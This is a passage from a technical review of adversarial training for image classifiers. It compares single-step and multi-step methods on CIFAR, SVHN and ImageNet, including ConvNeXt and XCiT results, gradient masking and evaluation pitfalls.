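GradAlign's CIFAR-10 settings carried over to the WideResNet, where at 8/255 it did slightly better than N-FGSM, with 50.0% robust and 83.2% clean accuracy against 49.5% and 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, though, the old penalty strengths led to collapse at budgets from 6/255 to 12/255. Using the strength meant for a budget 2/255 larger at each of these budgets prevented the collapse.

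Similar fixes failed on SVHN at perturbation sizes of 6/255 and above, where the old settings produced networks that gave almost the same answer for every image. De Jorge and colleagues tried a 25% stronger penalty, a 25% shorter step, and both together, but some or all runs still failed this way in every setting. At 10/255, their best reported result was 19.3% clean and 17.6% robust accuracy. This failure differs from catastrophic overfitting, which usually leaves clean accuracy high, and checking only for a gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy could miss it.

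If a method was tuned on one network, its published accuracy is best read as the accuracy it can reach on a new network after similar tuning. De Jorge and colleagues report no change to PGD-10's settings on the WideResNet, and PGD-10 training never collapsed there.

### ImageNet results without a multi-step reference

ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual test for larger images. Networks normally take its images as input at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives the attacker 150,528 values to change, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. The usual perturbation budget is 4/255, smaller than for CIFAR-10.

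Wong and colleagues reported in 2020 that RS-FGSM could train an ImageNet classifier to 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12 hours. The accuracy figure alone does not show what PGD training would have reached with the same recipe.

De Jorge and colleagues compared three single-step methods on ImageNet in 2022. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-50-10:

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
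|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.72% / 38.21% | 48.50% / 25.86% | 48.55% / 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 56.29% / 36.86% | 50.81% / 25.12% | 47.67% / 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 54.39% / 38.07% | 47.56% / 26.28% | 47.70% / 17.12% |

Plain FGSM collapsed at 6/255, while RS-FGSM and N-FGSM did not. The table has no multi-step row, so it is evidence about stability but cannot show whether single-step training matches multi-step training. According to the caption, N-FGSM is consistently more robust than the other methods, but plain FGSM is ahead by 0.14 points at 2/255. At 4/255, N-FGSM leads RS-FGSM by 1.2 points in robustness, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The table does not give the spread over seeds, so the smaller differences may be chance.

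Even the stability result is hard to interpret, because N-FGSM did not use its default settings. It used less noise than on CIFAR-10, and at a perturbation radius of 6/255 its gradient step was only 4/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of that length had been stable at a radius of 4/255, so the shorter step alone could have prevented the collapse. Running plain FGSM at a radius of 6/255 with a 4/255 step would show whether the shorter step is enough.

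N-FGSM also benefited from a change to the learning-rate schedule, which the researchers say they found by accident while debugging. They tried the new schedule on FGSM and RS-FGSM and saw no benefit, so the schedule doesn't make the comparison unfair. But results could depend heavily on tuning that few groups can do at this scale. At a budget of 2/255, the 2020 and 2022 results for RS-FGSM differ by six points, while the three methods in the 2022 table differ by at most 1.4 points. The later experiments mostly followed the earlier settings but did not resize the training images, which may explain part of the six-point gap.

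### Changing only the number of steps

Two papers vary the number of attack steps while keeping the ImageNet network the same. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They replaced its first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a ConvStem, which consists of two or three small convolutional layers. They generated the training attacks with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

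*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) used FGSM with one or two steps to adversarially train XCiT, a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention, instead of relying mainly on convolutions.

Both groups trained at 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget on 5,000 validation images:

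| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 50 | 1 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 300 | 2 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 300 | 3 | 72.70% | 50.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 250 | 2 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 250 | 3 | 75.18% | 56.28% |
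| XCiT-L12 | 110 | 1 | – | 43.78% |
| XCiT-L12 | 110 | 2 | 73.76% | 47.60% |

On ConvNeXt-T, the smaller of the two ConvNeXt networks, a second step raises robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The one-step model would count as matching the two-step model if the margin were two points, but it is unclear which would be more robust at equal clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues saw almost the same trade-off when they kept two steps but replaced ordinary PGD with APGD on a ConvNeXt-T without the ConvStem. Robust accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.0%. How the attack chooses its steps can therefore matter as much as whether it takes one or two.

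A third step adds 0.7 points on ConvNeXt-T at the same clean accuracy, but only 0.14 points on ConvNeXt-B, or seven images in a test set of 5,000. By the same estimate as for CIFAR-10, the choice of test images alone gives this difference a standard error of about 0.4 points. The paper also reports only one result per setting, without the spread over seeds, so the ConvNeXt-B result could reflect a small gain, a small loss or no change.

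Singh and colleagues conclude that two steps are a good compromise between robustness and training time, and a count of forward-backward passes roughly supports them. Over 50 epochs, one-step training takes 100 passes per image and two-step training takes 150, so one-step training could run for 75 epochs with the same computation. Training the two-step model for 300 epochs instead of 50 added 2.0 points of robust accuracy. If robust accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of epochs, training the one-step model for 75 epochs instead of 50 would add a little under half a point, less than the second step adds. These experiments didn't include a 75-epoch run to check this estimate, and the one-step model might gain more from longer training than the two-step model did.

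The ConvNeXt results don't compare single-step training with a strong multi-step baseline, because no ConvNeXt model was trained with more than three steps. On CIFAR-10, at the same budget of 4/255, PGD-2 training beat N-FGSM by 0.5 points, and PGD-10 beat PGD-2 by another 0.7. On ImageNet, single-step training could likewise trail a strong baseline by more than the 1.1 points between one step and two.

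### A large transformer that needed two steps

The difference on XCiT-L12 is 3.8 points, more than three times as large as on ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained two smaller versions of XCiT with one step and seen robust accuracy rise with size, from 41.78% for XCiT-S12 to 45.24% for XCiT-M12. The largest version, XCiT-L12, should have done better still but scored lower than XCiT-M12. The choice of attack nearly hid this:

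| Test | XCiT-M12, one step | XCiT-L12, one step |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 51.50% | 52.22% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 47.58% | 46.14% |
| AutoAttack | 45.24% | 43.78% |

XCiT-L12 is more robust than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10, but less robust under both of the stronger attacks. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks is enough to reverse the order, so it is a useful check that takes little compute during ImageNet experiments. XCiT-L12 loses 8.4 points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack, compared with 6.3 for XCiT-M12. This is consistent with partial gradient masking, although XCiT-L12 is far from a complete collapse.

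Several things make the 3.8 points hard to interpret. The researchers trained the two-step model because the one-step result was disappointing, and they report one run of each. If the first run was unlucky, a second one-step run might have recovered some of the loss. They also chose checkpoints by accuracy under FGSM, the same attack that the one-step model trains on. Since FGSM accuracy can rise when a network starts to mask its gradients, they may have picked a bad checkpoint over a better one. They did not train the smaller networks with two steps, so it isn't clear whether the second step matters only for the largest one.

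The small one-step transformer, XCiT-S12, appears less affected by gradient masking. Debenedetti and colleagues report that after the two APGD attacks had failed on 2,345 of the 5,000 images, FAB fooled the network on one of those and Square on none, which is evidence against severe masking. However, the remaining 2,344 images would give an accuracy of 46.9%, while the reported figure is 41.78%, so the count may come from a different version of the model.

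Readers who take these results from later papers should check the number of steps in the original paper. The comparison table in Singh and colleagues lists XCiT-L12 as a one-step model with 47.60%, but Debenedetti and colleagues report that this model was trained with two steps and that the one-step model scored 43.78%. The error would make single-step training look 3.8 points better than it was.

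### When the recipe changes too

In most published ImageNet comparisons, the models differ in much more than the number of attack steps used in training. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with one step and reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Singh and colleagues used two steps and reached 48.6%. The 4.2-point difference can't be attributed to the second step alone, because the later model also started from a network already trained on unaltered images, used much heavier augmentation and trained for 300 epochs rather than 110.

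The training recipe can matter much more than an extra attack step. With two-step training, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem scored 37.6% from a random start with basic augmentation. Starting from a network trained on unaltered images raised this to 42.2%, and adding heavy augmentation raised it to 47.5%. Together, these changes added 9.9 points, nine times as much as the second attack step did. With both changes, the one-step model reached 46.4% with 100 passes per image, fewer than half of the 220 used for the earlier ConvNeXt-T result of 44.4%. That count excludes the initial training on unaltered images, and the new first layer may also have contributed to the higher score.

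Good training recipes don't always transfer between architectures. Debenedetti and colleagues found that XCiT did best with light augmentation and a weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value. The same weight decay made PoolFormer, a related network, so unstable that they returned to the usual one. With heavy augmentation and the usual weight decay, ConvNeXt-T ended at 0.08% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. This is not catastrophic overfitting, because the network had learned nothing, though papers on ImageNet often call both a collapse.

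### How much a single step misses

The value of extra steps should depend on how close one step already comes to the strongest attack. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this at different points in training with

d = (loss after one step − loss after PGD-200) / loss after PGD-200

The closer d is to zero, the closer a single step comes to PGD-200, which is the standard because the loss stopped rising after about 100 steps. On 50,000 ImageNet images, one step approximated PGD-200 better on XCiT-S12 than on a ResNet-50 throughout training, and ConvNeXt resembled XCiT. But when XCiT-S12 was trained with heavy augmentation and low weight decay, one step was a worse approximation than it was on the ResNet-50. How well one step approximates PGD-200 therefore depends on both the network and the training recipe.

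The measure d divides by the whole loss rather than by the rise that the attack causes, so a network with a high loss on ordinary images can look easier to attack in one step than it is. Suppose the loss is 1.5 on the original image, 1.8 after one step and 2.0 after PGD-200. Then d is −0.1, a shortfall of only 10%, even though the single step raises the loss by 0.3, which is 60% of the 0.5 rise from PGD-200. Dividing by the rise would remove this effect.

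If the measurements are right, extra steps should help a ResNet-50 more than XCiT-S12 or ConvNeXt, and a heavily augmented XCiT most of all. The researchers did not test this by training these networks with different numbers of steps. The only XCiT they trained with both one and two steps, XCiT-L12, gained a lot from the second step, but they do not report d for it. The good result for XCiT-S12 may not hold for a network with four times as many parameters.

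ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem would be a practical network for properly testing whether single-step training matches multi-step training on ImageNet. Training it for 50 epochs with ten attack steps would take 550 passes per image, so three of these runs and three one-step runs of the same length would take 1,950. That is fewer than the 2,100 passes per image that Singh and colleagues used for their two 300-epoch runs of the same network.
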